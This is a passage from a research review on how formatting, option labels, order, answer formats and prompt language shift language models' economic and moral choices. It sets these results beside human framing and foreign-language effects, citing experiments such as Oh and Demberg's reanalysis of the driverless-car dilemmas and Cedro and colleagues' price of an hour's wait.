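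Separators can have much larger effects than spaces. Many tests give the model a few solved examples before the real question, with a separator between them. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator and changed nothing else. The gap in MMLU scores between the best and worst separators was 18 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 24 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 29 for Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Greater size did not reduce the gap, which on a test of common sense was 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 29 for the smaller one.

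For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the gap between the best and worst symbol was 46 points, mostly because of one symbol. The model scored 79 percent with "@" and 33 percent with "?", while its average over all 30 symbols was 69 percent, with a standard deviation of 9 points. The question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a typical change of separator.

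A question mark may also carry information. Placed between two solved examples, it could suggest that the preceding answer is part of a question. Su and colleagues found that telling the model which separator to expect made it more robust and raised Qwen's MMLU score by 14 points. This suggests that part of the problem is working out where one example ends and the next begins. People might have some difficulty with that too, but the experiment did not test any.

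Opinion questions come closer to preferences because they have no correct answer. *What's the Difference?* (Hedderich, Wang and colleagues, 2025) put 500 of them to a language model in three layouts. With a line break as the separator, the model agreed with about half of the statements and disagreed with the rest. Extra white space gave about the same split. With a double vertical bar, the model disagreed with 92 percent.

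With 500 answers in each layout, sampling noise would rarely produce a difference of more than about 5 points, so it cannot explain a shift of about 42. In addition, 23 percent of the answers copied the bar to divide up their text. The bar may carry some meaning, since two vertical bars stand for "or" in several programming languages, but that gives no obvious reason to disagree. The experiment did not include a group of people answering the same questions with the same separators.

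The totals for line breaks and extra white space are similar, but many choices on individual questions could still have reversed, as can happen when people choose twice between the same gambles.

Newer models seem to be less affected by stray characters at the edges of a prompt. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) added spaces, line breaks or quotation marks before and after the text of six multiple-choice tests. For each model, they took the kind of padding that lowered the score most on each test and averaged the losses. The average loss was 1.9 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5, compared with 6.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and 21.6 for Llama 3.1 8B. When they increased the padding for two of the larger open-weight models, spaces and line breaks lowered scores only a little, but quotation marks caused sharper falls.

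Even the small losses may overstate the effect of padding, because the worst of several scores tends to fall below the original by chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so they could not separate sampling noise from the effect of an edit. But a model can reverse many individual choices while losing little accuracy, as the GPT-3.5 results show. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 both date from 2025, so the figures may not hold for the leading models of late 2026.

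### The same text split at random

Language models can keep most of their performance when text is split into unfamiliar tokens. Zheng and colleagues gave three models trained to follow instructions 20 English-language tests, with the prompts randomly split into smaller pieces that the models had not been trained on. On average, Qwen 2.5 7B kept 93.4 percent of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 87.7 percent and OLMo 2 7B kept 73.1 percent. Splitting every word into single characters lowered performance further, but the models could still answer many of the questions.

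These percentages overstate how well the weaker models did, because guessing also earns marks on a multiple-choice test. OLMo's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 77.0 to 39.6 percent, about half its original score. Guessing among four options would earn 25 percent, so OLMo kept less than a third of its advantage over guessing.

All three models' performance fell more on multiple-choice questions than on questions that called for a short written answer. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a model writing a longer answer benefits from reading back its own output, which it produces in normal tokens. A model that replies with one letter doesn't get this benefit. If they are right, the usual one-letter format of choice experiments is among the most sensitive to unusual splits.

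The robustness comes from instruction tuning. Base models, which are trained only to continue text, produced strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin" when Zheng and colleagues gave them prompts split into characters. They seemed to capture some of the meaning but to treat the odd tokens as misspellings, and continued in the same style. Instruction-tuned models also treated the tokens as misspellings but replied in normal English, because their training separates the user's text from the model's reply.

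A different split can even improve performance. Llama 3.1 normally divides a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do when they add commas, accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5 to 70.2 percent. The split can therefore make the same information easier or harder for a model to use, which could matter when it chooses between gambles with long or unusual figures.

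English may be an unusually easy case because most of its common words are single tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the experiment with six tests in 27 languages and found larger losses for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model tested in both experiments. The table shows the average share of its normal score that each instruction-tuned model lost.

| Model | Tests | Random split | One character per token |
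|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20 in English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 in English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 20 in English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 across 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 6 across 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 across 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |

The tests differ, so language alone may not explain why Llama lost twice as much in the second experiment. But Ghosh and Jyothi also found that models were more sensitive in languages whose words the tokenizer normally breaks into more pieces. The same pattern appeared within English. Among science questions that a model had answered equally well under the normal split, each additional token per word cut the odds of a correct answer under a random split by about two-thirds.

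Across the 27 languages, short written answers generally lost more than multiple-choice answers, the reverse of what Zheng and colleagues found in English. It is therefore too early to say that one-letter answers are always more fragile.

Further training can reduce the sensitivity. When Ghosh and Jyothi trained models on text split in several different ways, the models became more robust, and training on English alone helped in other languages too. The instability therefore depends on how much the token splits varied in a model's training, which developers can change.

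## How much do option labels and answer formats decide?

Lettered options, numbered lists and instructions to answer in one word can all change a model's choices, and published experiments often vary two or more of them at once. People often encounter these formats too, although they never encounter an unusual split of text into tokens.

Suppose a prompt offers "A. $50 for certain" and "B. an even chance of $120 or nothing" and asks for one letter. The experimenter could change the order by listing the gamble first, the labels by calling the options 1 and 2, or the reply format by asking for a sentence instead of a letter. They could also change the task, for example by asking the model to divide $100 between a safe and a risky investment.

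Position bias is easily confused with label bias, a tendency to choose an option because of the letter, number or word that names it. Suppose option B is a gamble, listed second, and a model always chooses it. The model may prefer the gamble, the letter B or the second position. If it still answers B when the gamble becomes option A and is listed first, the gamble can't be the reason, but the letter or the position could be. To tell these two apart, the experimenter also needs prompts that list option B above option A.

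### The driverless-car dilemmas

The best-known example of relabelled options reversing a model's choice involves moral decisions. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, generated 50,000 dilemmas about a driverless car whose brakes have failed. In one, the car can either continue ahead and kill three elderly people crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Takemoto labelled the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2" and asked the models which was better. The design came from the Moral Machine, an earlier experiment on public opinion, so Takemoto could compare the models' preferences with people's.

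Each dilemma varies several features at once. To isolate one of them, Takemoto used a measure called the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, it is

AMCE = P(spared if young) - P(spared if elderly),

averaged over all the other features. If a model spares the young group 60 percent of the time and the elderly group 40 percent, the AMCE is 0.2. A value of zero means that age makes no difference. The measure is only reliable if age is unrelated to everything else that affects the choice, including which group Case 1 would save.

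Takemoto reported that the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 preferred to save larger groups, people of higher status, and passengers over pedestrians. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, reproduced these results almost exactly, then changed the labels to "(A)" and "(B)" without changing the dilemmas. Nearly every valid answer was then "(B)", and almost all the model's apparent preferences reversed.

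This result is odd because a model that always answers B does so regardless of age or status, so its AMCEs would be close to zero in a balanced experiment. Oh and Demberg therefore checked the dilemmas and found that the features were unevenly distributed. Choosing Case 1 meant saving the larger group in 75 percent of the dilemmas about group size (6,256 of 8,342). It also meant saving the pets, the elderly, the high-status, the fit and the male characters in roughly three-quarters of the dilemmas about those features.

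With this imbalance, a model that always chose the first case would get an AMCE for group size of 0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5. If new labels led it to always choose the second case, the AMCE would be -0.5. The model's preference for saving more lives would appear to have reversed, even though group size never affected its choices.

The imbalance explains the results with letters better than it explains Takemoto's original results. Under the original labels, 53 percent of Llama 2's valid answers were "Case 1". If its answers did not depend on the dilemmas, the AMCE for group size would be only 0.53 × 0.5 - 0.47 × 0.5 = 0.03. Any much larger preference must have another cause, such as a tendency to choose Case 1 more often in some kinds of dilemma than in others.

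Oh and Demberg then generated new dilemmas in which each feature was equally likely to appear in either case. Two versions of OLMo, an open-weight model, chose Case 2 at least 95 percent of the time and showed almost no preference on most features. Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed consistent preferences on several features, though many differed from those Takemoto had reported.

Oh and Demberg also relabelled the balanced dilemmas for four open-weight models. Changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed 53 percent of Llama 2's answers, 38 percent of Mistral 7B's, 36 percent of Llama 3 8B's and 20 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's. The temperature was 0.6, so some of these changes may be sampling noise, but Oh and Demberg do not report how often answers changed when the prompt stayed the same. Llama 3.1 70B's 20 percent is close to the rate at which people reverse repeated choices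 between gambles. However, adding double vertical bars to the original prompt changed only 11 percent of that model's answers. Sampling noise probably accounts for no more than those 11 points, which would leave about 9 for the new labels.

The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, answered some kinds of dilemma far more consistently than others. For dilemmas that differed in a single feature, Oh and Demberg compared the model's answers to the original prompt, an edited prompt, and the same edited prompt with letters as labels. They counted the answer as changed unless all three agreed, so answering by coin toss would produce a change in 75 percent of cases. Averaged over seven edits, the model changed its answer in 16 percent of choices between people and pets, 22 percent of choices between larger and smaller groups, and 70 percent of choices between men and women. The high rate for men and women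 may only mean that the model was almost indifferent between them.

A final experiment replaced the dilemmas with an easy choice between killing the pedestrians and sparing them without harming anyone else. Llama 3.1 70B answered correctly 99.7 percent of the time with the original labels and 97.7 percent with letters. Llama 2's accuracy fell from 91 percent to 53 percent, which is close to guessing. Its reversal on the dilemmas is therefore weak evidence about its moral preferences, since it could not reliably answer even this easy question when the options were labeled with letters.

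Oh and Demberg argue that such small changes would not substantially affect people's values. This is plausible, but they did not test any people. People do respond to labels that carry meaning, such as "I cheat" or the numbers on a rating scale. Researchers have not established that switching between neutral labels reverses people's choices, and such a reversal would be surprising.

### Letters and places in newer models

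The models Oh and Demberg tested are all old now, but label bias has not disappeared. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral dilemmas, 18 of which form the main analysis. The experiment varied labels and order independently, so that each letter appeared equally often in each position and with each course of action.

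Huang's measure of label bias is the probability of choosing a course of action when its label is A minus the probability when its label is B. A score of zero means the label makes no difference, and a score of 1 or -1 means the label alone determines the choice. The measure of position bias is the same difference, calculated for first and second place instead of labels A and B.

With reasoning switched off, Claude Opus 5 had a label score of -0.32, meaning it chose whichever option was called B about 66 percent of the time. When the labels were 1 and 2, the score was 0.01. Its position scores were also small, at 0.09 with letters and -0.01 with numbers. Claude Sonnet 5 was affected more by position than by labels. Its label scores were -0.07 with letters and -0.01 with numbers, but its position scores were -0.22 and -0.23, so it chose the second option about 61 percent of the time with either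 set of labels. Replacing the letters with numbers would remove most of the bias in Opus 5 but none of the position bias in Sonnet 5.

These are averages over all the dilemmas. Huang found that such biases were largest where the model was nearly undecided and vanished where it clearly favoured one course of action.

Labels may matter less when a question has a right answer. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of whether models can identify the moral of a fable, compared letter and number labels. GPT-4o performed about equally well with both, while Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed small differences. Llama 3.3 tended to favour the second option, and DeepSeek V3 chose the last option less often than the others. These tendencies persisted when numbers replaced letters, which suggests that position in the list caused them, although *MORABLES* describes them as a bias towards particular tokens.

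Warning a model about order and label biases doesn't seem to reduce them. In *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, Brucks and Toubia (2025) asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 to judge how similar things were, using every combination of option order and labels. Both the order and the labels biased every model's answers, and telling the models that the order and labels were random reduced neither bias.

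A safer approach is to vary the labels and check whether the result holds. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes experiments on choices between short-term and long-term outcomes. They use seven pairs of labels, including capital letters, Roman numerals, number words and a pair of geometric symbols. If a model favours the long-term outcome under all seven, a bias towards one label is unlikely to be the reason.

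### A letter or a sentence

Requiring a one-word answer can also affect which answers researchers count. Llama 2 sometimes replied that it could not choose between two cases that both involved deaths. Takemoto excluded such replies, which left about 80 percent of the dilemmas. The 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out.

Oh and Demberg tried to prevent refusals by telling the models never to start a reply with "I". With the original labels, this instruction changed 87 percent of Llama 2's valid answers. Random guessing would change about 50 percent, so the instruction must have pushed the answers systematically towards the opposite case. The instruction changed only 12 percent of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, about as many as adding vertical bars did.

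Huang instead let the models state their decisions in their own words, with no letters or numbers to choose from. Two other language models separately classified each reply by the course of action it favoured. Both found a clear decision in 97.5 percent of about 23,000 replies, and whenever both found a decision, they agreed on what it was.

Huang also asked the models to rate, on a numerical scale, how acceptable each course of action was. Each model's free-text decisions broadly matched its ratings across the dilemmas, with a typical correlation of 0.87. When Huang averaged the forced choices over both orders and both answer words, they matched the ratings equally well. This suggests that the biases distort a fairly stable set of judgements, and that a single forced answer is a poor way to measure those judgements.

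Free-text answers remove the labels, but the prompt still has to describe one course of action first, so position bias is still possible. Huang did not ask people to answer in both formats. The experiments also do not compare, for the same economic choice, a letter with structured output, such as an entry in a data file that another program will read. That comparison matters because software that acts on a model's decisions usually requires a fixed format.

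### Where a product appears in a shop

Position bias has direct economic consequences when a model shops for someone. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop displaying eight products in two rows of four. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in eight product categories, with 500 random arrangements per category. They also randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges such as "Sponsored" to estimate the effect of position separately.

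They fitted a version of the softmax formula to the choices, with a separate term for each row and column. The table shows what their estimates imply for eight identical products. Without position bias, each position would get 12.5 percent of the purchases.

| Model | Top left | Bottom right | Most favoured place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 4% | Top left, 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 5% | Second in the top row, 27% |
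| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 12% | Third in the top row, 20% |

We can also express the size of the bias as a price change. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, and a 17 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These effects are too large to dismiss as tie-breaking between nearly equal options.

Allouah and colleagues considered whether the models were having trouble reading a screenshot of the page. Strong position effects remained when they supplied the same products as a plain text list. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first place in the list, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. A model update can also change the bias. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the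 bottom row to favouring the top.

A preference for the top row could be reasonable, since real shops often put popular or relevant products first, and a model that has learned this may treat a high position as a sign of quality. This doesn't easily explain why one model prefers the second column and another the third.

People also respond to the order of products, but Allouah and colleagues did not test people in the same shop. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people more directly. Seventeen models chose between two products on separate pages, using 50 pairs, and 30 people each made 50 choices from the same pairs. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose the product they saw first, a difference that could be due to chance.

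On these pairs, order had a statistically significant effect on only 4 of the 17 models. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was 89 percentage points more likely to choose the first product, Llama 4 Scout 23 and GPT-5 17. Claude 3.5 Haiku was 35 points less likely to choose it. For another four models, the estimated effect was smaller than the human one. Cherep and colleagues conclude that the models were more biased than people on every measure, but for order this is true only of some models.

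Order effects became much more common when Cherep and colleagues used pairs of products with equal ratings, which left less to distinguish them. Order significantly affected 13 models, 12 of which favoured the second product. For Claude Sonnet 4, the effect grew from 9 points, which could have been chance, to 38. People might also be more affected by order when ratings are equal, but they saw only the original pairs. People do show order effects, but the largest effects in models are well above the 4 points found for people in this experiment and the 2 points found in telephone surveys.

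### Dividing a budget or picking from a list

The format of a task can affect whether a model's choices are consistent with one another. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 a series of 25 budgets. For each budget, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed from one budget to the next. Different versions of the task covered risky investments, payments now or in a month, sharing money with a stranger, and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times.

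No single answer is wrong in this task, but two answers can contradict each other. Suppose someone buys bundle X when bundle Y is cheaper, and later buys Y when X is cheaper. If they always want more of both goods, no fixed set of preferences can explain both purchases. Economists score such contradictions with the critical cost efficiency index. A score of 1 means there are no contradictions, and a score of 0.9 means they disappear only if we treat each budget as 10 percent smaller. We calculate from Chen and colleagues' figures that someone who divided the points at random would score about 0.72.

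They then presented the same task in two other ways. The first reversed the way the prompt stated prices, so that "1 point buys 0.8 kg of meat" became "1.25 points buy 1 kg of meat". The second asked the model to choose from a list of 11 possible results instead of dividing the points freely. The table shows the average scores.

| Task | People, original | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, reversed prices | GPT-3.5, list of 11 |
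|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky investments | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Now or in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Sharing with a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in the original format and much less consistent in the other two. When it shared money under the reversed prices, it was about as inconsistent as random choice. It also tended to give relatively more to whichever person had become more expensive to pay.

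Unlike most research on models' choices, this experiment also tested people. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 347 Americans to one of the same three formats. Reversing the prices lowered people's average score by 0.027 and the model's by 0.154. The list lowered the model's score by 0.147 and people's by 0.009. The decline for people was too small to distinguish from zero across the four tasks combined, although separate comparisons detected one for investments and for payments over time. Reversing the prices therefore affected people less than the model, and the list affected people only slightly, if at all.

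Reversing the prices is the only change that affects presentation alone. The list also removes most of the ways to divide the points, so it changes the options as well as their description. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 relied on familiar patterns when the format was unusual. Equal splits are common in texts about dividing things, which might explain why its choices moved towards the middle under the reversed prices. With the list, it tended to pick the first or last option. If the list ran in order from all of one good to all of the other, those options were also the most extreme allocations, so we can't tell whether the model picked them for their content or their position. Shuffling the 11 options would separate the two explanations.

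## Does a model choose differently in another language?

Translating a prompt replaces almost every token in it, but a good translation leaves the options and their consequences the same. Unlike an extra space, though, the language can be evidence about the user, for example about where they live. Bilingual people decide differently depending on which language they are using, so a change in a model's choices between languages could well have a human counterpart.

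### The price of an hour's wait

Cedro and colleagues, who also found the offer where a single space reversed the answer, ran the most direct test of how language affects an economic choice. They told six models to act as an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions. In the main scenario, the user has just arrived at an appointment and can get some of their money back by agreeing to wait. They have no other plans that day, and the waiting room has snacks and a bathroom. The model has to answer yes or no.

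The researchers offered payments at 100 levels between €0.10 and €1,000 for a 60-minute wait and repeated each offer five times at temperature 1. They then fitted a logistic curve to the answers, which has the same form as the softmax formula for two options:

P(accept) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a + bx))).

Here x measures the payment, and a and b are the values that best fit the answers. The model accepts half the time when a + bx = 0, or x = -a/b. Cedro and colleagues call this payment the price of inconvenience. It is roughly the offer at which the logits for "yes" and "no" are equal.

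They repeated the experiment in Dutch, French and Chinese, and in English with the user speaking in the first person. The table shows the price each model put on an hour of waiting.

| Model | English | Dutch | French | Chinese | English, first person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | €0.20 | €0.52 | €0.37 | €0.70 | €1.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | €0.96 | €1.72 | €6.14 | over €1,000 | €0.92 |
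| DeepSeek V3 | €1.82 | €2.59 | €3.95 | €4.26 | €4.41 |
| GPT-4o | €5.32 | €10.88 | €7.40 | €4.76 | €2.49 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | €7.95 | over €1,000 | €90.32 | over €1,000 | €2.93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | €11.09 | €29.99 | €16.34 | €5.94 | €6.74 |

Every model's asking price was higher in Dutch and French than in English. In Chinese, the price was higher than in English for four models and lower for GPT-4o and Claude. Llama's result is especially odd because its price hardly changed otherwise. It stayed at €0.96 whether the appointment was with a doctor, a lawyer or a hairdresser, and whether the user was a man or a woman.

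Sampling noise can't explain the larger differences. Claude's price had a standard error of about €0.70 in English and €1.80 in Dutch, far less than the €19 difference between the two prices. But those standard errors only measure variation between answers to the same prompt. Cedro and colleagues used one translation per language, so some of the difference may come from the translator's choice of words. Testing several independent Dutch translations would show how much.

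A model might also infer the local cost of living from the language and ask for more per hour where wages are higher. Cedro and colleagues doubt this, because French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher prices that did not correspond to a higher cost of living. The lower prices from Claude and GPT-4o in Chinese would fit this explanation, but no plausible wage explains turning down €1,000 for an hour in a waiting room.

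The prices above €1,000 may reflect a tendency for Llama to answer "no" in Chinese whatever the offer. The fitted curve would then show an extremely high price, just as a model that always answers "B" can appear to have moral preferences. This would still be a failure of invariance, since the same offer gets a different answer in a different language, but it wouldn't show that Llama puts a higher value on a Chinese speaker's time.

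### First-person wording and round sums

Rewording the English prompt sometimes changed a model's price as much as translating it did, or more. One rewording was in the first person, with the user asking for help with the decision and saying "I just arrived at an appointment". With this version, Gemini's price rose sixfold, more than it did in any of the other languages, and DeepSeek's more than doubled. GPT-4o's price fell by about half, a change about as large as its increase in Dutch. Most of the evidence that language matters far more than wording comes from Llama and Mixtral.

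The first-person version changes the model's role as well as the presentation. In the original, the model decides for someone who relies on it, while in the new version it helps someone who is present and asking. A human assistant might reasonably be more cautious in one role than the other. That could explain the shift if every model had moved its prices in the same direction, but Gemini and DeepSeek raised theirs, while GPT-4o, Mixtral and Claude lowered theirs.

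Some models also tended to reject offers of exactly €10, €100 or €1,000, even after they had started accepting smaller payments. Cedro and colleagues saw this most clearly in DeepSeek's decisions about waiting for an appointment and Llama's about waiting for a food delivery. A model that accepts a little under €10 but rejects €10 for the same wait violates dominance.

Most of the models turned down some offers of money for no wait, and when asked why, they often called the offer suspicious. Psychologists have found that people distrust free money too. Suspicion might explain why someone turns down a very large sum, but not why they reject €100 and accept slightly more. The prompt's unusual wording may have contributed to the rejection of round sums, because it always stated the euros and cents separately, so a round sum would have appeared as "10 euros and 0 cents". Cedro and colleagues didn't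 put any of their offers to people, so there is no equivalent evidence about how people respond to round sums.

### Lotteries in English and Chinese

In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared models' predictions with the actual choices of 997 survey respondents in Hong Kong and 145 in Nanjing. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, followed by nine or ten choices between lotteries. The researchers ran each choice three times and kept the majority answer.

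They summarised the choices with a standard measure of risk aversion, r, which assumes that a payoff of x is worth

U(x) = x^(1-r)/(1-r).

Someone with an r of zero cares only about the average payoff, and higher values mean a stronger preference for safety.

| Respondents | Actual r | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
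| Nanjing | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

In all four comparisons, the Chinese prompt moved the prediction further from the respondents' choices. Three of the shifts are modest, but GPT-4o's shift for Nanjing is large. One of the lotteries there offered an even chance of 3.85 or 0.10. By the formula, someone with the respondents' average r would value that lottery at about 1.82. GPT-4o's predictions imply a value of 1.51 in English and 0.67 in Chinese.

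Song and colleagues suggest that models trained mostly on English miss linguistic and cultural cues in Chinese. The models predicted other people's choices rather than making their own, so the experiment doesn't directly measure the models' attitudes to risk. It does show that a model's prediction can change when the same description of a person and a lottery is given in another language.

### Reasoning errors in English, Hebrew and Russian

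In a third comparison, *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models*, Grander, Mosub and Kordova (2026) tested both people and models. They gave three short problems to 58 people in English, 58 in Hebrew and 53 in Russian, and ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same number of times in each language.

In one problem, the task was to choose which passengers an airline agent should check to enforce the rule that anyone flying abroad must show a passport. The correct answer is the passenger flying to London and the one who shows only an identity card. People often also check the passenger with a passport, who can't break the rule. In another, it was to judge whether the letter R, or its equivalent, is more common at the start of a word or in third place. Third place is correct in all three languages, but words that start with a given letter come to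 mind more easily. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Problem | Language | People | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport rule | English | 19 | 84 | 98 | 100 |
| Passport rule | Hebrew | 29 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| Passport rule | Russian | 49 | 45 | 100 | 100 |
| Position of R | English | 24 | 59 | 72 | 95 |
| Position of R | Hebrew | 24 | 71 | 72 | 100 |
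| Position of R | Russian | 36 | 94 | 43 | 70 |

On the passport rule, Russian speakers did better than the other groups, while GPT-4o did far worse in Russian than in English or Hebrew. Claude and Gemini were almost perfect in all three languages. On the position of R, Russian helped GPT-4o and hurt the other two models, so a general weakness in Russian doesn't explain the results.

The third problem was whether "yes" or "no" is the more common word. In the text collections that Grander and colleagues used, "no" is more common in English and Hebrew, and "yes" is more common in Russian. Because the right answer changes with the language, GPT-4o's range in accuracy, from 3 percent in English to 92 percent in Russian, is poor evidence of instability.

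The human results also varied between languages, but different people answered in each language, having chosen the questionnaire in their main language. Differences in education or occupation between these groups could explain some of the variation. To learn whether language itself changes people's decisions, researchers need to assign bilingual people to a language at random.

### The foreign-language effect in people

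*The Foreign-Language Effect* (Keysar, Hayakawa and An, 2012) reports a series of randomized experiments on students who had learned a second language mainly in the classroom. In the first, 121 native English speakers who knew Japanese answered a version of the Asian disease problem. In English, 77 percent chose the sure option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and 47 percent when they were described as deaths. In Japanese, the percentages were almost the same for both descriptions.

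The Japanese experiment had only about 30 people per version, so its result alone couldn't rule out a substantial framing effect. But the same pattern appeared among Korean speakers answering in English and English speakers answering in French, and the reduction in the framing effect was clear when Keysar and colleagues combined the three experiments.

Another explanation was that people didn't understand the foreign text and chose at random. To test this, the researchers gave 84 English speakers a similar problem in Spanish about saving jobs. About the same share chose the sure option under the gain wording (75 percent) and the loss wording (71 percent). When the researchers made the sure option much worse than the gamble, only 14 percent chose it, so people were reading the options.

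A foreign language also made people more willing to risk a loss. In the final experiment, 54 English speakers received $15 and could bet a dollar at a time on a coin flip that returned $2.50 or nothing. They took 54 percent of the bets in English and 71 percent in Spanish. Keysar and colleagues suggest that a foreign language weakens emotional reactions and encourages deliberation. *Why Should We Study the Foreign Language Effect* reports that later evidence for the emotional explanation is mixed.

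The effect can be large in moral dilemmas. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Italian speakers considered whether to push a man off a footbridge to save five others from a runaway trolley. About 13 percent approved when asked in Italian, compared with about 40 percent when asked in English or German. The average effect across many dilemmas is smaller. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) pooled 97 results and found a small effect when the chooser would personally cause the harm, and no reliable effect in impersonal dilemmas.

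Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, combined 91 experiments on risk and moral dilemmas, with 13,886 participants. The odds of an unbiased or utilitarian answer were 1.34 times as high in a foreign language as in a native one. If half of people gave such an answer in their native language, about 57 percent would in the foreign one. But results varied so much that a similar new experiment could plausibly find anything from 22 to 86 percent. The average effect is fairly well supported, but it is a poor guide to what will happen with a particular problem and pair of languages.

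Familiarity with the language may account for some of the variation, though the evidence conflicts. Del Maschio and colleagues included two experiments in which Swedish speakers answered the disease problem. In one, 72 percent gave the biased answer in both Swedish and English. In the other, the share fell from 71 percent in Swedish to 52 percent in French. But across all 91 experiments, proficiency made no clear difference. Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, also found no effect of proficiency on moral choices, although the similarity of the two languages did matter. But Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that more proficient speakers made fewer utilitarian choices.

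Some experiments found no effect. Korn, Heekeren and Oganian (2018) gave 485 people a financial gambling task online and found that neither using a foreign language nor switching between languages changed the framing effect. Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, offered 281 Polish speakers gambles for real money, with the odds given in words such as "very likely". Participants took about half the gambles in both Polish and English, as a risk-neutral person would. Since they weren't risk-averse in Polish, the experiment couldn't show whether using English reduces risk aversion.

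*Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that the effect is strongest in emotional situations described in words. It is often absent when people see only a sum of money and a pie chart of the odds.

### Two languages, two cultures

Bilingual people may also associate each language with a different culture, so switching languages might bring different norms to mind. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes a way to separate this from the effect of using a foreign language. In one experiment on moral dilemmas, half the participants were Spanish speakers who had learned English, and half were English speakers who had learned Spanish. The effect depended on whether the language was foreign to the participant. If English itself encouraged certain choices, it should have done so in both groups.

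Culture or local experience may still matter in other cases. The same review describes research in Hong Kong, where Chinese speakers were more willing to be vaccinated against COVID-19 when they read about the vaccine in English, because they trusted the information more. That shift depends on how people in Hong Kong regard English, so it might not appear elsewhere.

People can also decide differently in two languages they have spoken since childhood. Del Maschio and colleagues describe an experiment with people who spoke both Italian and Venetian, a regional language of Italy. Participants' emotional responses to the two languages were similar, but 64 percent gave the biased answer to the disease problem in Italian and 36 percent in Venetian. Neither poor comprehension nor emotional distance easily explains this difference. One proposal is that people recall memories and social norms more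 easily in the language in which they learned them.

### Is the model making an inference about the user?

A model that receives a Chinese prompt might reasonably infer that the user lives in China and adjust its answer to local prices or customs. In that case, the language carries information about the user, so a different answer wouldn't necessarily violate invariance. A study can check for this by stating the user's country in every version and changing only the language.

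*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models with questions about individual and collective values. Stating the user's country moved all three models' answers a long way towards collective values. When the country was already stated, switching from English to the user's native language moved Claude's answers further towards collective values and Gemini's back towards individual ones. At most one of these two language effects can bring the answers closer to the users' actual values.

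The lottery experiment gives a similar reason for doubt, because prompting in Chinese made the predictions worse. The prompts already stated each respondent's city, so the language added little information about where they lived. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025), Chinese prompts helped most models predict Chinese opinions about capitalism but didn't consistently improve their predictions on other subjects. Models may be drawing cultural inferences from language, but often inaccurate ones.

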